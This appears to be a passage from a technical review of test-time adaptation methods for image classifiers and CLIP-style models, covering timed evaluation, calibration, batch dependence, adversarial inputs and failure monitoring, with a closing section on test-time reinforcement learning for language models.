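| MEMO | 54 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4 | 82.0 |

SAR falls from second place to fourth. DDA, which uses an image generator to make each picture look clean again, does no better than the fixed network. A corruption has only about 780 batches, so DDA is still processing the first batch when the last one arrives. SHOT improves slightly, perhaps because it does better with fewer updates.

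The time limit can also lower a method's error. In the test without resets, Tent's error fell from 84.6% when the stream waited to 65.6% at a constant rate, which gave it fewer chances to train on its own wrong predictions. But the limit raised the error of RoTTA, one of the few methods that cope with correlated labels, from 26.5% to 49.0% on a correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, compared with 43.5% for the fixed network.

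### Tempora's objections and its replacement

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, keep the constant stream but object to how Alfarra and colleagues set it up. Alfarra and colleagues tie the stream's rate to the network's own speed, so a slower network gets a slower stream, whereas a real camera has a fixed frame rate. Their setup also assumes that a second copy of the network can label every batch without adding any time, but a small device may not have the resources to run one. Two more objections concern the rounding and are easiest to see with numbers.

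If a batch arrives every 100 ms, a method with one copy of the network that takes 120 ms to label a batch and adapt to it will handle only half the batches. It starts batch 1 at 0 ms and is still busy when batch 2 arrives at 100 ms, so batch 2 is lost under the rounding rule. It finishes batch 1 at 120 ms and is then idle until batch 3 arrives at 200 ms. A method that takes 190 ms also handles 50% of batches, so speeding it up to 120 ms earns no credit.

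Tempora adds a buffer that holds the newest batch until the next one arrives. The method takes batch 2 from the buffer at 120 ms, finishes it at 240 ms, and then takes batch 3. It falls 20 ms further behind with each batch and loses only batch 6.

| Time per batch | Batches handled, no buffer | Batches handled, with buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 90 ms | 100% | 100% |
| 120 ms | 50% | 83% |
| 190 ms | 50% | 53% |
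| 210 ms | 33% | 48% |

Tempora counts a lost batch as wrong, so a method's score is the share of batches it handles multiplied by its accuracy on them. If the fixed network keeps pace and gets 30% right, and the 120 ms method gets 45% right on the batches it handles (both figures invented), the method scores 22.5% without the buffer and 37.5% with it. Adapting therefore looks worse than using the fixed network without the buffer, and better with it. The buffer also delays some answers, because a batch can wait up to 100 ms before the method starts on it.

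Something very similar happened in the real tests. AdaBN, a form of BN adaptation, needs about 41 ms per batch on Sreeram and colleagues' graphics card, and their fastest stream delivers a batch every 39.9 ms. Without the buffer, AdaBN missed half its batches because of that one-millisecond overrun and scored 15.9%, below the fixed network's 18.2%. With the buffer, it handled 97% of them and scored 30.8%.

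The method rankings change with the rate of arrival:

| Score (%), ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Time per batch | Stream waits | Every 160 ms | Every 80 ms | Every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMF | 160 ms | 49.1 | 48.9 | 23.9 | 11.5 |
| ETA | 98 ms | 48.4 | 48.4 | 39.2 | 18.7 |
| SAR | 195 ms | 44.1 | 35.5 | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Tent | 97 ms | 42.9 | 42.9 | 34.9 | 16.6 |
| AdaBN | 41 ms | 31.7 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
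| No adaptation | 39 ms | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

CMF, which filters its updates to reduce the network's drift, scores highest when time is ample. ETA scores highest at 80 ms and AdaBN at 40 ms. At 40 ms, CMF handles only a quarter of the batches, so it couldn't reach AdaBN's score even if it labelled that quarter perfectly.

Sreeram and colleagues also score two situations in which no batch is lost. In one, a user waits for each answer and values it less as time passes. They multiply accuracy by

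$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)}$$

where d is the extra delay, λ the fixed network's time and T the total wait at which an answer loses half its value. ETA adds about 58 ms. For an impatient user with T = 50 ms, κ is about 0.15, and ETA's 48.4% shrinks to 7.2%. With T = 1 second it keeps 45.6%. In the other situation, a device can spend only a fixed total time on adapting, and then has to freeze the model. With one second, ETA adapts to 18 batches and then labels almost everything wrong, for an overall 0.9%. With eight seconds it reaches 46.9%. Sreeram and colleagues blame BN statistics that were not yet mature when the model froze. But 18 batches contain 1,152 pictures, and Wu and Johnson got good statistics from 1,000, so the fault probably lies in how the software averaged them.

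With no time limit, CMF came first on 10 of the 15 corruptions and ETA on none. When each corruption was tested under 16 time limits of these three kinds, ETA came first in 103 of the 240 comparisons and CMF in 29.

An untimed score is inflated for any system that can't keep up with its inputs, but it reflects a real gain for a hospital that processes its slides overnight. Users between those cases can time the method on the hardware they plan to use. The strictest time limits may be less common in practice than they seem. A stream that delivers 64 pictures every 40 ms carries 1,600 pictures a second, which Sreeram and colleagues equate to about 53 shop cameras. Pictures from 53 cameras won't all be blurred by the same greasy lens, yet every batch in their test has a single type of corruption. One camera at 30 frames a second takes just over two seconds to fill a batch of 64, which is long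 enough for every method in the Tempora table to finish on that graphics card. In that case, waiting for the batch to fill delays the first picture far more than the adaptation does, and neither timed test includes that wait.

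## What an accuracy score leaves out

A classifier can adapt fast enough for the packing line and label most parts correctly, but still be awkward to work with. If a customer complains about a bolt in a box of screws, the factory will want to know why the classifier mislabelled it. Under batch adaptation, part of the reason may be the other pictures in the same batch.

### One picture, two labels

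Suppose a network has one channel and calls a part a bolt if the channel's normalised value is above zero, and a screw if it is below. A certain part gives a raw value of 5. It could arrive in either of two batches of four (all the numbers are invented):

| Batch | Raw values | Mean | Standard deviation | The value 5 becomes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.71 | +1.41 | Bolt |
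| B | 5, 7, 6, 6 | 6 | 0.71 | −1.41 | Screw |

The picture and the learned weights are the same in both rows. Statistics vary much less between large, well-shuffled batches, so in practice the label should flip mostly for pictures already close to the decision boundary.

An auditor needs every picture in the batch to reproduce an answer given under BN adaptation. With Tent, the auditor also needs the scale and shift parameters in use at the time, which depend on all the earlier batches and their order. A hospital that had to explain one patient's result might therefore have to keep other patients' slides. It could instead store the batch's means and variances, which come to about 53,000 numbers for a ResNet-50 with 26,560 BN channels. The auditor could use those to repeat the calculation, but not to find out which slides had shifted the averages.

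Wu and Johnson write that using batch statistics at test time is "often not a legitimate algorithm", because the model no longer predicts each sample independently. They make an exception for a type of object detector that picks out hundreds of regions in an image and classifies each one. The regions from a single image form a batch, and normalising over them raised the detector's average precision, a standard detection score, from 40.1 to 41.3. So they object only to batch statistics that use information from other images.

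### Error bars on an adapted score

If a batch happens to have unrepresentative statistics, they affect every picture in it, and several errors can occur together. Average accuracy is then less certain than the number of pictures suggests. The usual formula for samples that come in groups gives the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]}$$

where p is the accuracy, n the number of pictures, m the batch size and ρ the correlation between two results from the same batch. With 50,000 pictures and an accuracy of 50%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

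| Correlation ρ | Batches of 8 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 1 (all right or all wrong together) | 0.63 | 1.79 | 5.00 |

The bottom row shows the worst case that Nado and colleagues conjecture, in which only the number of batches counts. They expect the effect to be modest when batches are small relative to the test set. They don't estimate ρ, but it is probably tiny for shuffled pictures. Experimenters can calculate error bars without knowing ρ if they resample whole batches instead of single pictures.

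With online methods, a bad update in one batch affects all the later ones. The independent unit is therefore the whole run, and the experimenter has to repeat it with the pictures in different orders.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* resamples the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Tent gains 13.3 percentage points over the fixed network (95% interval 10.3 to 16.3), and BN adaptation gains 12.2 (9.4 to 15.1). The intervals are wide because the gain varies so much between corruptions, which matters to anyone whose own corruption isn't in the set. The paper concludes from the overlap that Tent's lead over BN adaptation is not established. This seems too cautious, because both methods were tested on the same 75 conditions, so the resampling should use the difference between them. Tent is also ahead on average at all five severities.

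The averages also hide some losses. Each adaptive method does worse than the fixed network in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions. These are mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the fixed network is already right at least 90% of the time.

### Confidence after adaptation

The factory might send every part that the classifier labels with less than 80% confidence to a human inspector. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are right. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

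$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_i-\mathrm{conf}_i\big|$$

Here bin i holds n_i of the n predictions. If a classifier gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points. Its ECE is their average, 7.5%.

A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. A classifier that gave every class in a ten-class task a probability of 10%, and was right 10% of the time, would have a perfect ECE of 0. Nado and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence.

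Nado and colleagues found that batch normalization (BN) adaptation generally improved calibration on corrupted pictures. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 became slightly less confident, and it was right more often at any given level of confidence. On ImageNet-V2, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 8.5% to 6.5%. But the ECE of an ensemble of ten networks, which was already well calibrated, rose from 2.0% to 2.6% on ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-C, the ensemble's ECE also got worse while its Brier score improved, which they attributed to the way ECE sorts predictions into bins.

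Later studies of Tent and its relatives found the opposite effect. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, used Tent to adapt a network to CIFAR-10-C pictures with Gaussian noise. Calibration error tripled between the start and the end of the stream, and it rose steadily although the corruption never changed. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports error and calibration together on ImageNet-C:

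| Method | Error (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8 | 5.3 |
| Tent | 51.0 | 12.6 |
| SAR | 45.2 | 10.3 |
| Ranked entropy minimisation (new method) | 39.2 | 8.7 |

All three methods label more pictures correctly than the fixed network, but they are more poorly calibrated. The most accurate of the three also has the lowest ECE, so greater accuracy doesn't necessarily bring greater overconfidence.

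The difference between BN adaptation and Tent comes from what each one computes. BN adaptation optimizes no objective and only brings drifting values back into their training range. Very large values inside a network tend to produce very confident predictions, so bringing them back into range usually lowers confidence. The adapted values still don't match those from training exactly, which Nado and colleagues suggest may explain why confidence stays below its level on clean pictures.

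Tent rewards confidence directly. With two classes, let z be the gap between their scores, so that the first class has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the entropy H is

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)$$

Gradient descent moves z against this slope, and so further from zero. The formula doesn't use the correct label. A part with z = 1 has a confidence of 73% and goes to the inspector. If updates push z to 1.5, confidence rises to 82% and the part goes straight into a box, even though there is no new information about it.

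Accuracy can still improve because Tent changes parameters that all the pictures share, so a change that suits the clear pictures can also move a doubtful one to the correct side of the boundary. Calibration worsens when confidence grows faster than accuracy. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) finds that entropy minimisation raises confidence at every severity, and does so faster at higher severities, where a network is wrong most often. In the experiments in *COME* (2024), Tent's uncertainty dropped quickly, but its false positive rate fell only briefly before rising.

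The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number chosen on labelled data. It suits a model that doesn't change after that number is chosen. Nam and colleagues used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 to CIFAR-10-C and found an ECE of 22.7% with a temperature chosen on clean data. Their method changes the style of a picture's internal features 20 times and uses the share of predictions that stay the same as the confidence. It lowers that confidence if the prediction also stays the same when the content is scrambled, since such a prediction can't depend much on the object. This reduced the ECE to 6.4% but required extra computing for every picture.

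### Inputs that spoil the batch

When predictions depend on statistics shared across a batch, a bad input can cause errors on the others. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, using medium-severity ImageNet-C pictures in batches of 200. Replacing 10% of a batch with deliberately harmful inputs raised a ResNet-50's error rate on the untouched pictures from 47.8% to 79.0% with BN adaptation, and from 45.5% to 75.0% with Tent.

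The experiment assumes an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can see the other pictures in the batch. Few outsiders would have that access. The risk seems small for a factory with its own camera and larger for a public service that pools strangers' uploads. Blending the training statistics with the batch's, as Schneider and colleagues do for small batches, reduced the harm. In their tests, Wu and colleagues could give the training statistics up to 60% of the weight before accuracy on ordinary corrupted batches fell, but this did not remove the problem. Methods that adapt to a single picture and then reset avoid it.

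Inputs can also do accidental damage. *SoTTA* (2023) mixes irrelevant pictures into CIFAR-10-C streams at the highest corruption severity and scores the model only on the relevant pictures.

| Accuracy on relevant pictures (%) | Nothing added | Photographs from CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| BN adaptation | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
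| Tent | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 36.0 |
| SoTTA (new method) | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

Half of each stream is irrelevant, which is a high proportion, and a camera that recorded pure static that often would be faulty. The digits and the CIFAR-100 photographs are closer to what a careless user might upload. When these are mixed in, BN adaptation loses only two or three points, while EATA, the most accurate method on the unmixed stream, loses 18 to 26. The new method adapts only to a small memory of confident predictions, balanced by class, and steers the model towards parameter values that single updates can't easily disturb. A benchmark could include such a stream with little extra work, because the irrelevant pictures need no labels.

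### Noticing failure without labels

A factory that doesn't label its pictures won't see accuracy fall. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues propose tracks the average error since deployment, with uncertainty measured as one minus the probability of the model's top class:

1. Before deployment, the monitor runs the original model on 1,000 labelled clean pictures. It records the error and picks the uncertainty threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones.
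2. After each update, it runs the new model on the same clean pictures and picks the threshold again. Otherwise Tent, which lowers uncertainty everywhere, would slip under a fixed threshold.
3. It averages the share of stream pictures above the threshold, and subtracts the share of clean pictures that were above it in step 1 although the model had them right. What is left is a lower limit on the stream's error.
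4. It subtracts a margin for chance and raises the alarm if the result exceeds the clean error (plus its own margin) by more than a tolerance, usually 5 points.

If 45% of stream pictures are above the threshold and the correction is 5%, the lower bound on the error is 40% before applying the margin. The guarantee limits false alarms. With the paper's settings, if the true average error never passes the limit, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 20%, however long the stream. That is a rather lenient limit, and there is no similar guarantee that the monitor will catch a real failure. The guarantee also depends on the stream not producing too many false positives, which nobody can verify without labels.

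The tests covered Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. The alarm stayed silent on clean ImageNet pictures and on satellite images, where error rose slowly but stayed within the tolerance. It sounded within 25 steps on severe Gaussian noise, and it also detected a real rise in error on school portraits from later years than the training data. Schirmer and colleagues then set Tent's learning rate so high that it put every picture in the same class, and the alarm sounded soon afterwards. For methods that adapt only the last layer, the alarm failed under severe shifts because uncertainty was too weak a signal. Distance from the nearest class's typical features worked better.

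An error rate averaged since deployment reacts slowly to late failures. Suppose a model with a clean error of 20% keeps that error rate for 10,000 batches and then gets everything wrong. Even with perfect knowledge of the labels, the average would take another 667 batches to pass 25%. With batches of 64, that is nearly 43,000 images. The owner could restart the monitor every day, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

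An alarm also doesn't show that adaptation caused the error. On severe noise, the error is far above the clean level with or without adaptation, and switching Tent off in response could increase it. Hwang and colleagues use a narrower check that does implicate the adaptation. Their method stores one example per class and periodically reclassifies them with the current model. If a large share now falls into a single class, the model has collapsed and the method resets it. This check would miss a model that is merely overconfident.

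### Freezing the statistics

The best reply to the worry about dependence is to freeze the first batch's statistics, which Nado and colleagues did with little loss of accuracy or calibration. In the example with bolts and screws, the factory would store batch A's mean of 4 and standard deviation of 0.71. The part with value 5 would then be normalised to +1.41 and classified as a bolt, whatever other parts were in its batch.

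Freezing the model resolves several of the objections above. An auditor needs only the stored numbers and the disputed picture. A harmful picture that arrives later can't affect the results for other pictures, and staff can look through the first batch before they freeze the model. Because the model no longer changes, the factory can label a few hundred hazy pictures and choose a temperature that stays valid as long as the haze lasts.

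Freezing the model also stops it from making errors on later pictures depend on one another, so the ordinary standard error applies, but only to that frozen model. If the factory had frozen the model adapted to batch B, it would always label the same part a screw. A benchmark that scores frozen models should therefore repeat the test with several first batches and report the spread, which ought to be small with 500 varied pictures and larger with eight.

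*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026) takes a similar approach with transformers. It trains small add-on layers in advance to move a corrupted picture's internal features towards those of a cleaner version. The layers can then stay fixed, or an online version can adjust only how strongly each one acts. On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, a vision transformer with the online version had an ECE of 9.5%, compared with 18.0% for earlier adaptation methods. The online version lowers entropy as Tent does, so its better calibration may come from adjusting so few numbers.

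Freezing the statistics doesn't resolve the objections about the first pictures after a change or about using a different network for each condition. Someone also has to notice when the condition ends and replace the statistics.

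## Whether large pretrained models still gain

The networks that gained most from adaptation in 2020 had been trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, so defenders of single-input scores can argue that a better network wouldn't need a batch. Networks pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images are a test of that argument. If adaptation no longer helps them, an adapted score adds little to the fixed one, and there is little reason to report both. If it still helps, even in networks without batch normalisation (BN) layers to correct, the question of whether benchmarks should allow adaptation will remain after BN correction falls out of use.

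### The losses of 2020

Schneider and colleagues adapted two sizes of ResNeXt-101 that had been pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The 32x48d version is the wider of the two.

| ResNeXt-101, by training | mCE, fixed | mCE, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 32x8d, ImageNet only | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| 32x8d, Instagram first | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| 32x48d, Instagram first | 45.7 | 47.3 |
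| ImageNet with DeepAugment+AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 |

The two 32x8d networks share an architecture, so the Instagram pretraining must be what removed the gain. A good starting score alone doesn't remove it, since the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix starts 1.2 points ahead of the larger Instagram network and still gains 6.5 points. Its lead grows to 7.7 points when it adapts and the Instagram network stays fixed, which is the better setting for each.

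Nado and colleagues found a similar loss with Noisy Student, an image classifier from Google, which did worse on ImageNet-C with statistics from the test batch than with its stored ones. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) describes the classifier's training, in which a teacher network labels 300 million unlabelled pictures, a student network learns from those labels, and the student becomes the next teacher.

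The two teams explain the losses differently. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training on so many pictures removes the shift in channel means and variances, so a foggy picture produces much the same averages inside the network as a clear one. Replacing the stored statistics would then change almost nothing, as happened with the smaller Instagram network. Nado and colleagues believe that many of the 300 million pictures resemble ImageNet-C's corrupted images. The stored statistics would then already reflect such pictures and be better than an estimate from a small batch.

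Nado and colleagues didn't test their explanation. Schneider and colleagues' comparison of the 32x8d networks shows that pretraining makes the difference, but not how, and they measured the shift in a ResNet-50. Measuring it in the Instagram networks could decide between the two explanations. Schneider and colleagues would be right if clean and foggy pictures gave nearly the same averages, but Nado and colleagues' explanation would look better if the averages still differed.

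### Gradient steps on a pretrained network

In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), several of the same researchers took gradient steps on the scale and shift of each BN channel and reported gains regardless of architecture, size or pretraining. Their largest network was Noisy Student's EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million parameters. Its mCE is 28.3 without adaptation, and the paper's best adapted result is 22.0.

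The paper's preferred method is robust pseudo-labelling (RPL). Some of the network's own predictions are wrong, so RPL uses a loss that gives doubtful ones less influence:

$$\ell=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the label it chose. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Compared with cross-entropy, the loss multiplies each picture's influence on the network's training by p to the power q. With q = 0.8, a picture labelled with 90% confidence keeps 92% of its influence, and one labelled with 30% confidence keeps 38%.

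At least for Noisy Student, then, the adaptation method caused the 2020 loss, and the pretrained model could still gain from adaptation. The 2021 gains required a few passes through the test images, which is more practical for a hospital with stored slides than for a car. The paper also describes fixed scores as relevant for systems that meet very different shifts in an unpredictable order.

### Models that match pictures with words

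Much of the recent work adapts vision-language models, above all CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text. Dong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels*, describe how it classifies. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into another, and it chooses the class whose phrase lies closest to the picture:

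$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_x,t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_c\exp\big(\cos(f_x,t_c)/\tau\big)}$$

Here f_x is the picture's features, t_c is the features of class c's phrase, and τ is a temperature, typically 0.01. Dividing the similarities by such a small number makes CLIP's confidence very sensitive to small differences between them. With two classes, similarities of 0.25 and 0.24 give the leading class a probability of 73%, while 0.25 and 0.22 give it 95%.

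A user can change CLIP's classes by typing new names, with no training. So adaptation can correct for a corruption such as haze, or fit the general model to a narrow task such as telling aircraft apart.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, mostly measured the second. They ran 15 adaptation methods on 15 datasets, because earlier papers had often copied each other's baseline figures despite using different checkpoints and phrases. Their benchmark, TTA-VLM, fixes the starting weights, the phrase, how images are altered and the order of the test stream. None of the datasets has added corruptions. Ten cover narrow tasks, such as pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images, and the other five are ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

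Eight of the methods are episodic. Most of them make 63 altered copies of a picture, use them to improve the prediction, and then start afresh with the next picture. The earliest, TPT, keeps the copies that CLIP labels most confidently and adjusts the numbers that represent the phrase to lower the entropy of the average prediction. ZERO takes a vote among the confident copies, without any training.

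The seven online methods use information from earlier pictures. TDA stores the features of some past pictures with their predicted labels. ECALP builds a graph that links test pictures and class phrases, then spreads labels between neighbours. Sheng and colleagues gave all seven methods one picture at a time, so the "batch" here consists of the earlier pictures in the stream. "Episodic" can also be misleading, since Dong and colleagues use it for adapting to a batch of test pictures.

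| Average accuracy (%) | No adaptation | TPT | Best episodic | Best online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ten narrow tasks | 55.84 | 57.80 | 57.80 (TPT) | 59.38 (ECALP) |
| CLIP ResNet-50, five ImageNet sets | 44.19 | 47.21 | 47.47 (ZERO) | 48.07 (BoostAdapter) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ten narrow tasks | 63.71 | 64.85 | 64.86 (MTA) | 67.95 (ECALP) |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, five ImageNet sets | 59.10 | 62.42 | 63.84 (ZERO) | 63.95 (DMN) |
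| SigLIP ViT-B/16, ten narrow tasks | 73.89 | 74.12 | 74.12 (TPT) | – |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, five ImageNet sets | 69.01 | 69.87 | 73.47 (ZERO) | – |

(ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. SigLIP is a relative of CLIP with a different training loss, and Sheng and colleagues tested only episodic methods on it.)

Sheng and colleagues conclude that later methods add little to TPT, a method from 2022. That is certainly true of the episodic methods on the narrow tasks. But it understates what the online methods add, since ECALP beats TPT by 3.1 points on CLIP's vision transformer. ECALP is also much faster, taking 77.5 seconds for 1,000 pictures, compared with 441.5 for TPT and 70.5 with no adaptation.

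Some of these gains do not depend on a shift in the inputs. TPT raises the accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 by 2.6 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, nearly as much as its average gain of 3.1 points on the four ImageNet variants. BN adaptation, by contrast, tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. TPT and ZERO seem to be better ways of classifying any single image, so their scores belong in the fixed track with MEMO's.

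The online gains are uneven. ECALP raises the vision transformer's accuracy on satellite images from 42.2% to 55.7%, almost a third of its total improvement over the ten tasks. Satellite images share an overhead view that is probably rare on the web, so they may be the closest the benchmark comes to a uniform batch.

Before adaptation, SigLIP scores about ten points higher than CLIP's ViT-B/16. It gains less from adaptation on the narrow tasks, where most methods fail to beat the unadapted model. ZERO, the best method for SigLIP on the ImageNet sets, lowers SigLIP's accuracy on the narrow tasks from 73.9% to 71.4%.

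Models also gain less from adaptation if they were trained on labelled data before deployment. CoOp learns CLIP's prompt from 16 labelled images per ImageNet class. TPT adds 0.9 points to a CoOp-trained ResNet-50 on the narrow tasks, compared with 2.0 for plain CLIP. TPT slightly harms TeCoA, a version of CLIP trained to resist adversarial attacks, but ECALP adds 5.0 points to TeCoA.

### Confidence and stored mistakes

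Every method that Sheng and colleagues checked made the confidence of CLIP's ResNet-50 less reliable on average.

| Expected calibration error (%) | Ten narrow tasks | Five ImageNet sets |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| C-TPT | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| TDA | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| TPT | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| ECALP | 32.2 | 53.0 |

C-TPT is a variant of TPT that keeps the features of the class phrases close together. On the narrow tasks, it is 0.4 points less accurate than TPT but avoids most of TPT's damage to calibration.

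ECALP has the best accuracy on those tasks and by far the worst calibration. On ImageNet-Sketch, it classifies 37.3% of images correctly, with a calibration error of 62.4%. Those figures add up to 99.7%, which suggests that it assigns nearly 100% confidence to every answer, right or wrong. A factory that sends doubtful parts to an inspector couldn't use these confidence scores without recalibrating them.

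Sheng and colleagues also removed half of the class names and tested whether low confidence could identify pictures from the missing classes. They measured how often a picture from a remaining class got higher confidence than one from a missing class, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP scored 66.2%, and the episodic methods scored between 62.1% and 65.6%.

Results on adversarial images were more mixed. CLIP's vision transformer classified 1.8% of them correctly without adaptation, 1.9% with TPT and 37.7% with ZERO. However, the attack targeted unadapted CLIP, and an attacker who planned for ZERO's vote might do better. Mixing adversarial images into a stream lowered accuracy on the untouched images by more than a point for five of eight online entries, though six of the eight still beat unadapted CLIP.

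Sheng and colleagues suspect that some online methods store the adversarial pictures and then learn from them. A store can go wrong without an attacker, too. For a picture with features z, a typical cache-based method adds a bonus to class c for each stored picture that it has labelled c:

$$\text{score}_c=z\cdot t_c+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cache},\;\hat y_i=c}\alpha\,e^{-\beta(1-z\cdot f_i)}$$

With α = 1 and β = 5, a stored picture with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.61, and one with a similarity of 0.6 adds 0.14. When the cache is full, the method removes the picture with the least confident prediction. A picture misclassified with high confidence therefore stays in the cache and keeps biasing predictions for similar pictures towards the wrong class.

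In *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found this kind of decline: the labels of the stored pictures became less accurate as testing went on. Their remedy compares the labels a picture gets from several differently worded phrases, and gives priority in the cache to pictures whose labels agree.

### Transformers and CLIP on corrupted pictures

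The vision transformer in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* gained more than 33 points at severity 5, which shows that a network without BN layers can gain from adaptation. The result is weaker evidence about pretraining. Without adaptation, the transformer was no more accurate than the ResNet-50 with group normalisation, so whatever pretraining it had didn't make it robust.

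Tent raised the transformer's average accuracy but lowered its accuracy on snow from 15.9% to 8.8% and on frost from 26.5% to 15.9%.

CLIP is a better test of broad pretraining, and its accuracy also drops sharply as corruptions get stronger. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, attribute this to CLIP's training on captions. They argue that its image features are heavily biased towards word meanings, so the features of a badly corrupted picture land near a wrong phrase and CLIP is confident in the wrong answer. Tent then makes CLIP even more confident. At severity 5 on ImageNet-C, CLIP with Tent classified only 25.2% of pictures correctly, with a calibration error of 40.0%, and many of its wrong answers had over 95% confidence.

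Their own method adds a second pretrained network, DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions. It averages the two networks' scores and then adapts CLIP by making this quantity small:

$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)-H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i$$

Here H is entropy, p_i is the prediction for picture i, and B is the batch size. The first term rewards confident predictions, and the second rewards spreading the batch's predictions over many classes. The full method leaves the least reliable pictures out of the first term. It beats the best earlier CLIP method by 4.8 points on ImageNet-C and cuts the calibration error to 4.8%.

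Some of that lead may come from the second network, which the earlier methods didn't have, and some from how well the spreading term suits the benchmark. Suppose a batch holds four pictures, all of cars, and the model labels each one a car with probability 1. Both terms are 0, so L = 0. If the model instead labels two of them pedestrians, also with probability 1, L falls to −0.69, so minimising L favours the wrong labels. This hardly matters on shuffled ImageNet-C batches, but on a motorway it could reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing, as SHOT-IM's similar objective did on whole video tracks.

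The method also depends on the batch to let DINOv2 use CLIP's class phrases, because it works out how the two networks' features vary together across the current batch. The same picture can therefore get a different label in a different batch, even without BN statistics. The objections about auditing and independence apply to this 2026 method much as they did to BN adaptation.

Test streams haven't changed much either. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP at severity 5 on one corruption at a time, in batches of 64, and lets the model keep its updates within each stream. Two of its settings have one pair of values for CIFAR-10-C and another for the other datasets, so someone with a new kind of picture would have to choose between the pairs. Sabour and colleagues are stricter in one respect, since the correction layers for CLIP that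 they test on frost were trained without it.

These experiments show that a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of pictures can still gain from adaptation. CLIP's ViT-B/16 is small by the standards of late 2026, though, so the experiments can't show whether today's largest models would gain too.

### Language models that train on test questions

A language model can adapt to a test in a similar way. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers:

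1. The model answers the same question many times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the provisional label.
3. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

If a model attempts a sum eight times and gets 42 five times, 36 twice and 40 once, the method rewards the five attempts that reached 42, whether or not 42 is correct. Like Tent, it makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, and it works only where that answer is right often enough.

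Zuo and colleagues report that training raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from 2024, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics contest. The trained model also did better than a majority vote among the original model's answers. That comparison matters because voting, like ZERO, needs no training and uses one input at a time.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the critics' best evidence. It trained the same model on separate questions with random rewards. The model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 for rewards based on the correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Much of this model's improvement may therefore come from bringing out habits it learned in pretraining, and little from the majority answers. An evaluator can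 check for this by repeating the training with random rewards and on several model families.

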